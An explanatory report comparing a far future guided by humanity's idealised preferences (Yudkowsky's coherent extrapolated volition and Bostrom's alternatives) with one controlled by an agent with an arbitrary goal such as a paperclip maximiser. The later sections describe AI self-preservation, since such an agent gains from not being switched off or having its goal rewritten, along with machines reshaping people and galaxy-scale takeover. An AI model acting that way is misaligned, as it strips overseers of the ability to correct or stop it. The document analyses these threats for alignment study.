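# Guiding the long-run future by people's idealised preferences, compared with control by agents with arbitrary goals

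## What is being compared, and by whose standard

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what should guide the far future. One proposal is to follow the wishes people would have if they were better informed and had thought more, combined across everybody who counts. In the best-known version, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) should first work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, then act where those wishes agree. The alternative is a future controlled by agents whose goals nobody chose for their merit. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

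About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach of a civilisation that starts from Earth, according to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. The comparison is between two uses of those galaxies. In the first, some process finds out what people would want on reflection and arranges the galaxies accordingly. In the second, an agent with an unrelated goal arranges the same galaxies for that goal. The question is whether the first future is better than the second and, if so, by how much.

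### Preferences, idealised and combined

A preference is a comparison that belongs to an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", where the agent may be one person or a group. Such a preference is a fact about the agent and does not settle whether X is better than Y in any impersonal sense.

People's actual preferences can be incomplete or circular. Most people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. The Encyclopedia's example of circular preferences is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps, she has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

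An idealised preference is what a person would want after some specified improvement, such as full information, more thought or freedom from inconsistency. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky's version extends this to what people would want if they knew more facts, had more time to consider the arguments, and understood themselves better, perhaps with more self-control.

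Anyone making the comparison has to specify how preferences are improved, because the answer may depend on it. Some gaps in a person's preferences can close in only one way once she learns or thinks enough, others could close in several ways, and some may never close. If many human preferences could go several ways, "what she would want on reflection" has no single answer until someone specifies how she reflects. More fundamentally, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that preferences adequately represent human values, partly because some values resist measurement on a common scale and partly because people construct many preferences as they go.

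An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Majority votes and auctions are examples. An arbitrary-goal agent is a powerful agent whose goals were not selected for being good by human or moral standards. "Arbitrary" describes where the goals came from, so the agent may still be intelligent, and its goals need not be as odd as making paperclips.

Lock-in occurs when early decisions fix the course of the future so that later people cannot change it. It matters here because the first wave of space settlement could capture nearly all the resources anyone will ever have, as Forethought points out, so the galaxies may be divided only once.

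### Winning by definition

If someone defines "good" as "what idealised people would choose", then the future guided by people's idealised preferences is better by definition, whatever the lives in it are like and however many there are.

Some people sincerely hold a theory close to this definition. On the view that Arbital sets out, to ask what is right is to ask where one's present way of deciding would lead, given more knowledge and more argument. This view is attractive because it allows that one can still be wrong. A pill that made you approve of murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that made you miscount six apples would not change how many there were.

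The classic objection comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that for any natural property proposed as the meaning of "good", a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Nobody can sensibly ask in the same way whether a triangle has three sides. One of the definitions Moore considered, "satisfies a desire we desire to have", is similar to idealised preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) reports the standard reply, which is that an identity can hold without being obvious from the words, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Critics answer that the thought experiments that work for "water" fail for "good". The exchange therefore neither refutes the theory nor establishes it.

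Arbital's version of the theory also defines "right" separately for each person at a given moment, which matters more for comparing the two futures. When Ann says "right", she means what extrapolating her own wishes would yield. A future that follows humanity's combined wishes is therefore guaranteed to be better by Ann's definition of "right" only if those wishes match what she herself would come to want. Whether they match is a factual question about people, and quite possibly they don't.

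Moral realism, as used here, is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realism denies this. (The Stanford entry uses a broader definition, on which realism requires only that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three kinds of anti-realist: those who think moral judgments do not aim at truth, those who think they aim at truth but are never true, and those who accept moral facts but think the facts depend on us. It illustrates the last view with a diamond, whose price of $1,000 depends on what people think, although its being carbon does not. A theory on which idealised attitudes make things good makes goodness depend on attitudes, as the price does, although Arbital calls its own theory realist because it leaves a fact to be right or wrong about.

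Comparing futures doesn't require settling the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Those preferences may rank futures differently for each person, whereas the correct moral view would give one ranking for everyone.

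### Three standards

Comparing the two futures requires a standard of judgement, meaning the values by which someone scores both, stated separately from the process that produces either future. This report relies mainly on three such standards.

One standard is a person's own reflective values. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much he would, on reflection, value what a given agent would make of the galaxies. This standard may favour a future guided by people's idealised preferences less than it seems to. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeats one perfect experience for ever, or with blissful lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky has written as if either would destroy nearly all value. If both sides kept those views after reflection, each might value the other's ideal future about as little as it would value a universe of paperclips.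 Carlsmith, however, thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips by his own values.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, so it gives human preferences no special weight. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that, by this standard, it is unclear whether AIs that share human preferences would produce a better future than AIs that do not, since AIs without human preferences might be conscious and enjoy getting what they want. Given the same facts about the AIs, the essay finds the case for shared preferences much clearer on views that give weight to the survival of the human species or to the people now alive.

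A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. The size of that extra weight can determine whether a future is better than an empty universe. Suppose a future contains 60 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, measured so that a total utilitarian counts them equally. The total utilitarian scores it at 55. Someone who multiplies suffering by 10 scores it at 10, and someone who multiplies it by 20 scores it at −40, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill, who does not hold a suffering-focused view, puts his own multiplier at around 4 to 10. The most extreme position is strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, so no amount of happiness can outweigh any of it.

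### A scale from empty to best

On Forethought's scale, multiplied by 100, an empty universe scores 0, the best achievable future scores 100, and futures worse than an empty universe have negative scores. Forethought defines zero as human extinction with no morally valuable successor, so a universe full of happy machines would not score 0 merely because humans had gone.

A future scores 50 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the best future, which scores 100, and an empty one, which scores 0. This assumes a standard that ranks every pair of prospects, and does so consistently, so the scale can't represent a view on which some futures are incomparable. Strict negative utilitarianism also fits awkwardly, since on that view no future is better than an empty universe and none can score above 0.

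Where futures are uncertain, the usual summary is expected value, the sum of each outcome's probability times its value:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

MacAskill uses illustrative figures close to his own views: an 80 per cent chance that humanity survives this century, and a future worth 10 if it does. Counting failure as 0, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If one of the twenty percentage points of failure instead leads to a future worth −1,000, that one per cent chance is enough to make the expected value negative, at 8 − 10 = −2.

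How value grows with resources matters as much as the probabilities. On a linear view, twice the resources, well used, bring twice the value. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would then achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, so that a modest share of resources achieves most of it. Forethought tests the two on a "common-sense utopia": a hundred billion happy and free people at any time, on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose, with very little suffering among animals or machines. Its scores, which are illustrative, come out like this on the 0-to-100 scale:

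| Future | Unbounded, linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.01 | 80 | 80 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst achievable | −100 | −100 | −1,000,000 |

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against taking a tiny score, such as the 0.01, to mean a barren future. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score just as low.

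A ceiling gives the easy result suggested by the 80 only if it is fairly low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then anything humanity does covers such a short stretch of the curve that the stretch is practically straight, and the view behaves like a linear one.

Scores from different standards are also hard to average. Fixing 0 and 100 at the same two futures for every view makes each view's influence depend on the size of the universe, even though the method looks neutral. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged this way would have had to cut the weight of the linear view to less than a billionth, which Forethought rightly calls absurd.

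### Four assumptions to watch

Much of the disagreement about the two futures comes from different assumptions about whether people's idealised preferences converge, who holds power, whether anyone guides the future at all, and how much weight to give bad outcomes.

Convergence means that different people, or different ways of reflecting, arrive at the same values. If they do, the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters. Today's broad agreement on health and wealth is weak evidence of convergence, because those goods are useful for almost any aim. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Similarly, people whose values are close now may diverge after much more reflection.

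The distribution of power matters more the less people's values converge. If everyone would reach the same values and act on them, even a dictator might use the galaxies well, and Forethought found that a surprising number of its early readers believed this. If people's values end up far apart, it matters a great deal whether one person or many own the galaxies, and whether the owners can trade.

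It is also possible that nobody aims at a good future, and that habit, competition and self-interest determine the outcome. Forethought's toy model of this case treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the future averages about 3 on the 100-point scale, because a single low factor makes the whole product low. A good future is more likely if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

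The way a view weighs bad outcomes can reverse its ranking of futures, even when a future is almost entirely good. Suppose one world has ten units of good and one of bad, and a second has five units of good and none of bad. A bounded view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling ranks the first world higher. A view that limits the good and the bad separately before combining them usually ranks the second higher, because extra good adds little near the ceiling while the first unit of bad counts almost in full. This effect becomes extreme at the scale of galaxies. Suppose one flourishing star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count symmetrically. On the separate view, a civilisation across all 10²² reachable stars scores below 50 if it contains a single star system's worth of bad.

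## Yudkowsky's proposal: coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wrote his 2004 essay for programmers who might one day have to choose a superintelligence's goal. He set aside the engineering, including the problem of how a machine could keep the same goal while rewriting its own code, and asked what the programmers should have the machine do if they could make it do anything. His answer, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was to base the goal on what humanity would want if it were wiser, instead of writing a list of good things.

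### Fred and the two boxes

One of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks you for box A. You know it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he chose box A only to get the diamond.

Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. You could hand him box B, tell him where the diamond is, quietly move it into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. A theory of what people would want therefore also needs an account of how to act on the answer, and much of the essay is about that.

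Now suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and you want to know what program he would have a superintelligence run. He would need years of education before he could say. Depending on chance events during those years, he might write quite different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Yet today's Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. So although some of his wishes depend on how his education goes, he would keep others after almost any amount of learning.

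Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from Fred's present mind to his volition a "dynamic". Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't ensure that it extrapolates Fred's volition, because that depends on which changes it makes to him. For example, someone could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant, read his wishes from the waving of its leaves, and call that a dynamic for extrapolating his volition.

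### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky's definition idealises people in four ways. The first two are that they "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred needed to know more in the example of the boxes. Thinking faster also includes thinking for longer and more cleverly. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. In both examples, the person finds a better way to achieve the same aim.

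The third clause, which concerns what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were", can change their aims. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says that someone must stop Steve from hurting people, but he hates Steve and has invented this justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The example is persuasive because the murder violates Fred's own standard. If he were proud of his hatred, this clause would give no reason to leave the murder out. Philosophers have doubted, on other grounds, whether an improved version of a person is a good judge of what that person should have.

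The fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people form their values among other people. The machine has to estimate how they would influence one another, including the social pressures that make people kinder. People might want it to ignore some influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. Before working out what Fred wants, the machine determines which of his desires he would want it to count. If people would prefer a different procedure, the machine may revise or replace this one.

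Consulting a person's wiser self to find out what wisdom is could easily become circular, because one would already have to know which self is wiser. Yudkowsky avoids this by going in steps. The machine works out what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then what that slightly wiser Fred would count as wisdom, and so on until the answer stops changing. Because the process starts from each person as he is, it may give different answers for different people.

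### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky gives three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow that down, your volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you had it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would agree as soon as you heard it. At a medium distance you would need a long education before it became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible, however patiently someone explained.

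Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate one another's volition only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at this kind of extrapolation and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. The machine may go further because, by assumption, it predicts better and has no inclination to meddle. These are strong assumptions, and without them Yudkowsky's warning about politicians applies to the machine too.

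### From agreement to action

In the essay, coherence means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions. It rises with the number of people who agree and with how strong and settled their wish is, and it falls when others actively disagree, though less if their disagreement is muddled. A weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent.

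Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining wishes of different strengths. If 60 people each had a wish of strength 1 and 10 opponents each had a wish of strength 7, the minority would win by simple addition, 70 to 60. At strength 5 it would lose, 50 to 60. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which is an old problem in the theory of voting and bargaining.

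The rules also require less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one, and the machine should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the machine cannot predict what people would decide, it leaves the options open. If human wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it must suspend its work, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

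This asymmetry gives some protection against terrible outcomes but makes the best ones harder to reach. It also depends on how one describes the choice, because forbidding every use of a distant galaxy except one steers it towards that use. The rule therefore works only with a measure of how narrow a range of futures is, which the essay does not provide.

### Why the essay was obsolete in two days

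Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Once the machine has an answer, it puts in place whatever people would have chosen, which might be a constitution, a legislature, another superintelligence or nothing.

Yudkowsky also had opinions about what a good society would be like afterwards. He called this society a "Nice Place to Live". It would have a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for everyone to learn. One existing background rule, which he would get rid of, is that people grow old, lose neurons and die. He thought that programmers should not write such rules into the initial dynamic, because the rules are guesses about what people want, make the program harder to get right, and may be difficult to remove later.

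Two days after drafting the essay, Yudkowsky decided he had broken his own advice by putting rules that belonged to a pleasant society, the rules about coherence and influence described above, into the initial dynamic. If every change needs a compromise, then so does abolishing that requirement, and humanity might stay stuck with the programmers' first draft. He now thought a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He left the original rules in the published text but noted that they might still have a place in the initial dynamic if they did not cause this kind of inertia.

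So Yudkowsky withdrew part of the procedure but kept the idea of asking humanity. The withdrawal matters because the essay's main protections for people with unusual values are a clear minority's power to outweigh a muddled majority and the low bar for saying no. If a strong enough majority can rewrite the whole procedure, it can rewrite those protections too.

In a mailing-list message from that June, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) refined the proposal by writing that the machine should determine what extrapolated humanity would decide, and that determining what humanity would want is only a special case. A machine built to satisfy human wishes as fully as possible could do so by altering people until they were easy to satisfy. He wanted the machine to treat its decisions as an approximation of humanity's, so that it would alter people only if humanity would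 decide to do so.

### The arguments for it

In the essay, Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority. He says that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him, and that there are things he would refuse to help people get even if they all coherently wanted them. He therefore does not defend CEV by defining its output as good, and his arguments for it have to rest on some other standard.

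One argument is that a short list of principles leaves too much out. Suppose, as a simplification, that what people care about is a sum of 245 components:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅

Programmers with ten commandments might manage to install rough copies of the first ten components. The machine would then pursue those ten and ignore the other 235, and might, for example, keep everyone from harm even if that meant taking away their liberty. Extrapolating whole minds avoids the need to write the list. This is a strong argument against short lists but a weaker one for CEV, because an extrapolation can also lose components, and a programmer who has misdescribed "knew more" may not notice which ones are gone.

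CEV also leaves room for moral growth. Yudkowsky was writing within living memory of the time when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to find some present practice just as appalling. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A machine with today's morality built in would preserve such mistakes for ever. In a later version of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. But growth is good only in a good direction. The definition relies on more facts and more argument, which are plausible signs of a good direction, but it is an open question whether they are enough. The 2004 essay says of the claim that extrapolation finds what is best in human nature, "I think. I'm not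 sure about this part."

A third attraction is that the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. But they choose the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting procedures might settle into different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He did not mind, provided they all led to futures that were good places to live. As a safeguard, he limited how often the programmers may try again if they dislike the result. Three attempts let them choose among three futures, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and he thought that anyone who needed so many should rethink the whole strategy. The limit keeps the programmers from retrying until they get a future that suits them, but it does not reduce how much the outcome depends on the first design.

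He also hoped that CEV would give people less reason to fight over who builds the machine. His test case is a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are intelligent, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. "Follow the Qur'an" would be useless, because the American would ignore it. He might only take advice that he would also want them to follow, which leads both sides to something like extrapolating everybody's volition. Each side can accept this because it expects that people who knew more would come to share its view.

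On Arbital he compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. The comparison is fair if there is a shared answer to find. Otherwise one side will lose, and a side that suspects it will lose has a reason to fight. Even in Yudkowsky's telling, the terrorists begin to worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim and ask for an extrapolation long enough for everyone else to accept Islam, so the two sides could fight over its length. A reader commenting on the Arbital page argues that equal weights would massively reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so someone who mainly wanted to prevent conflict might give the powerful more weight.

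Coherent extrapolated volition also includes a way to end the procedure. If people would, on reflection, not want their extrapolated volitions to run anything, the machine replaces itself with something else or shuts down in an orderly way. A machine with fixed commandments has no such safeguard. But the safeguard relies on the same extrapolation as the rest of the procedure, so a machine that misjudges what people would want will probably also misjudge whether they would want it to stop. The safeguard therefore protects against a bad plan when the machine extrapolates correctly, but hardly at all against a faulty machine.

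### Majorities, individuals and rotten people

Many readers asked why the machine should not give each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky answers that a collective procedure can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individuals could not later redesign the rules between them. The programmers would have to get all of those rules right on the first try, including what counts as an individual, which is hard to settle for infants.

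This is a good reason not to freeze the rules early, but a collective procedure can also make irreversible changes. For example, a majority might use its first decision to remove the minority's vote. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, but he wasn't sure that it is correct. He had once been a stricter libertarian himself.

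The worry about majorities gets worse if most people are selfish. If only 20 per cent of humanity is kind, even after extrapolation, the rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone who owns computing power do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the voters, and the victims would have no vote. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility. On a suffering-focused view, it could make a future that followed humanity's wishes worse than an empty universe, and perhaps worse than a universe of paperclips.

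One of Yudkowsky's replies is that people who call humanity rotten are comparing it with a better standard, which comes from a human mind, so extrapolation can find it there. This shows that the critic holds the standard, but not that the other 80 per cent would adopt it. Another reply is that kindness adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi loved everyone, so his wishes reinforce those of other people like him. This helps where groups hate each other and both have votes. It doesn't help the tortured beings, because the majority is indifferent to them rather than hateful, and one person's indifference doesn't cancel another's.

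Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, though it would be the obvious repair. He said that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself. In the meantime, the programmers could decline to run the machine but could not steer it.

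### Should anyone look first?

Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to inspect the future the machine predicts before the result becomes irreversible. The judge would return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop, and so could not adjust that future to suit their own preferences.

A good future might look terrible to a decent judge. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, many would have recoiled, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. Yudkowsky took it as certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. On Arbital he uses the Greeks to illustrate the risks of looking at the predicted future and of not looking. They may reject a fine future because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle, but if they virtuously refuse to look, a fault in their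 program may turn their world into paperclips. One safeguard he mentions is to put the volunteer who looks in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else about the predicted future gets out.

The Last Judge would be a reasonable check on malfunction, since a judge would be very good at spotting a universe of paperclips. It would be a poor check on values, because moral progress and moral decay would both horrify the judge, who would be much worse at telling them apart. In 2004 Yudkowsky left open whether to have a Last Judge, and said the decision should depend on the theory of how to build such machines.

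On Arbital he later proposed a more elaborate check in case most people turn out to be selfish. The machine works out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of the project's contributors, which can only approve or reject the first. If it rejects the first, the machine recalculates everyone's CEV without the parts of anyone's extrapolated mind that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV then votes on this second result, and if it rejects that too, the machine shuts down. People who would have ignored everyone else cannot fairly complain when others leave that part of them out. But the check gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, weighted by how much each contributed, which partly breaks the promise that the builders would get no extra vote.

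### What remains when people disagree

The machine acts only where wishes agree, so it might end up with nothing to do. LessWrong, a discussion site with its own encyclopedia, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" describes the parts of an extrapolated volition the machine should act on, and that he doesn't assume the whole will be coherent. In his 2004 essay, he accepts that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. The programmers may then try extrapolating to a different distance or taking the steps in a different order, but they must not force an answer.

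Yudkowsky thought a total failure to find agreement was unlikely. His example on Arbital is that people disagree about pizza toppings but agree that they don't want to be eaten by a paperclip maximiser. A machine could act on that agreement without settling the disagreement about toppings. If there were no agreement even about being eaten under some definition of volition, he would suspect the definition. The machine wouldn't need precise predictions either. Yudkowsky thought 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would support some proposal might be enough to write the next procedure. He expected CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to do the rest themselves.

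The filter therefore probably leaves only a basic minimum, with no extinction and perhaps no ageing or hunger. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, that may be nearly enough. On a linear view, nearly all the value depends on what happens to the galaxies, and people who disagree about a galaxy can't each get their way as they can with pizza toppings. If the machine leaves the matter open, whoever gets there first will decide, unless people also agree on a rule for dividing the galaxies up. The reader who commented on equal weights saw this problem too. Abundance will satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but many also have preferences about the world at large, and satisfying any of those takes resources that someone else would use differently.

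### Doing what is right instead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed CEV at length and described two alternatives. In one, which he called moral rightness, programmers tell the machine to do what is morally right and rely on its intelligence to work out what that is. Nobody has to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the machine acts rightly even if humanity's extrapolated wishes are immoral. If it finds that there are no moral truths of the required kind, it can follow CEV instead or switch itself off.

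However, a machine that does what is morally right might be bad for people. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes an example from Bostrom. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine might convert the reachable universe into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not that material, so everyone would probably die.

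Under Bostrom's other alternative, moral permissibility, the machine chooses the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV would most prefer. This leaves plenty of room for human wishes if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but almost none if morality permits only the best action, in which case the two alternatives are effectively the same.

Bostrom leaned towards a compromise in which the machine turns some hundred billion galaxies into pleasure but keeps the Milky Way for humans, other animals and their descendants. He thought that someone could prefer this and still give morality great weight. Häggström objects that the choice to keep the Milky Way affects only that galaxy, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to judging it. Under the compromise, the Milky Way might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings when it could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström writes that choosing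 this would dwarf every other immoral act ever committed on Earth, although he shares Bostrom's preference for the compromise.

Bostrom measures the loss from the preserve as a fraction of the possible good, which is tiny, while Häggström measures the absolute amount, which is enormous. If value increases linearly with resources, the absolute amount matters and Häggström is right. If value has an upper bound, the other galaxies would already bring the total close to it, so the loss could be negligible. Either way, a person who gives up all but one galaxy for morality's sake is giving morality great weight in the ordinary sense.

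Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, doubts that anyone needs to choose between CEV and morality first. If people care about objective morality, a machine that follows their extrapolated wishes will also give it weight and investigate what it is. To the extent that they don't, the two proposals diverge, and a moral realist has a reason to prefer Bostrom's first alternative. Grace, however, asks whether an objective morality that nobody cared about would be relevant.

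### A goal for later

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a plan for the first superintelligence, which he hoped to see running before somebody else built a worse one. In the later Arbital restatement, he still described CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for people who were extremely confident that they could give a machine a very complicated goal. He thought the first system should instead carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger. The project could then attempt CEV with a second system, as everyone on it had agreed in advance.

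One reason was that CEV is an open-ended mission, and such missions are harder to make safe than limited tasks. It is also a strange goal that refers to itself, and its basic terms, such as "know more", are complicated and loaded with values. A machine would probably need to learn to understand what its programmers mean before anyone could explain CEV to it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that one way of combining people's wishes, which starts from a lottery over who becomes dictator, could let a spiteful 1 per cent extort the whole future from everyone else. He wrote that anyone who would miss that flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

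This lowers the chance that an attempt at CEV would reach the future it aims at, without making that future any worse. Suppose that a direct attempt has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 80 on the 100-point scale and otherwise leaves the universe empty. Its expected value is 0.05 × 80 = 4. If a limited first system works 40 per cent of the time, and a later attempt at CEV then works half the time, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 × 80 = 16. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Yudkowsky's later advice to start with a limited system and attempt CEV afterwards.

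He has since become more pessimistic about the first step. He has written that the people now building AI probably couldn't get a superintelligence even to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, and do nothing else, and that CEV is much harder. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* lists the book and governance work among the recent results of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky does not seem to have disavowed CEV as a goal for people who could safely give it to a machine, but as of 2026 he does not think anyone can.

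## An agent with an arbitrary goal, from paperclips to trained AI models

If nobody can yet give a superintelligence CEV as its goal, the first superintelligence may have a goal that nobody chose for its merit. Yudkowsky expects a future controlled by such an agent to be worth almost nothing. He argues that an intelligent agent can have nearly any goal, that nearly any goal would give it a use for the galaxies, and that very few would lead it to use them well.

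### From intelligence to paperclips

In 2012 Bostrom named the first of these claims the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal, where intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A paperclip maximiser could understand chemistry, economics and moral philosophy better than any human and still care only about paperclips. Its understanding would give it no reason to change its goal, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

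Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover the moral truth and not care about it, whereas a moral realist might hope that it would act on what it discovered. Even if a fully rational agent would have to care, a machine could be excellent at planning without being fully rational in that sense. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not how likely a particular way of building them is to produce a paperclip maximiser. Much of the disagreement below is about that likelihood.

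The second claim is that agents with very different goals have similar intermediate aims. An agent can usually get more of what it wants if it has more matter, energy and computing power, and less if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goal. But an agent that cares only about what happens this week has no use for a distant galaxy. The claim is most plausible for goals without a natural limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

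If nothing in a universe of paperclips is conscious, the future scores about 0 by total utilitarianism, by a suffering-focused view and by most people's reflective values. It could also score lower. An expanding paperclip maximiser would keep other civilisations out of galaxies where they might one day have lived, whereas human extinction in a nuclear war would not. An indifferent agent might also cause suffering as a by-product of its work.

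Paperclips are an easy case, because the agent cares about nothing that people value. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile also covers agents that care about nearly everything people value. For example, the future that repeats one perfect experience for ever could come from a machine that has every human value except the dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out a single value could make the future worthless, and that this was true of more than one value, though not of all.

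### Nine goods out of ten

Whether leaving a good out of an agent's goal ruins the outcome depends on how goods combine. Suppose there are ten goods, such as friendship, knowledge and play, and an agent divides a budget of 100 among them. Each good is worth the square root of what the agent spends on it, so the first unit spent on friendship adds more value than the last.

If the total value is the sum of the ten square roots, the best plan is to spend 10 on each good, which achieves 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6. An agent that ignores one good spends 11.1 on each of the other nine and achieves 9 × √11.1 ≈ 30, or 95 per cent of the best. An agent that cares about a single good achieves √100 = 10, or 32 per cent. If the total is instead the product of the ten square roots, both agents achieve 0, because each spends nothing on at least one good.

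| Spending | Goods add up | Goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on each of ten goods | 100% | 100% |
| 11 on each of nine, 1 on the tenth | 98% | 49% |
| 11.1 on each of nine, 0 on the tenth | 95% | 0% |
| 100 on one good | 32% | 0% |
| 100 on paperclips | 0% | 0% |

Even when goods are multiplied together to give the total value, devoting a single unit to the neglected good raises that total from zero to about half the maximum. The disaster therefore requires an agent that provides none of the neglected good. We can reasonably expect this of an agent that doesn't care about that good and has another use for every atom, but an agent that cared about it slightly would do far better.

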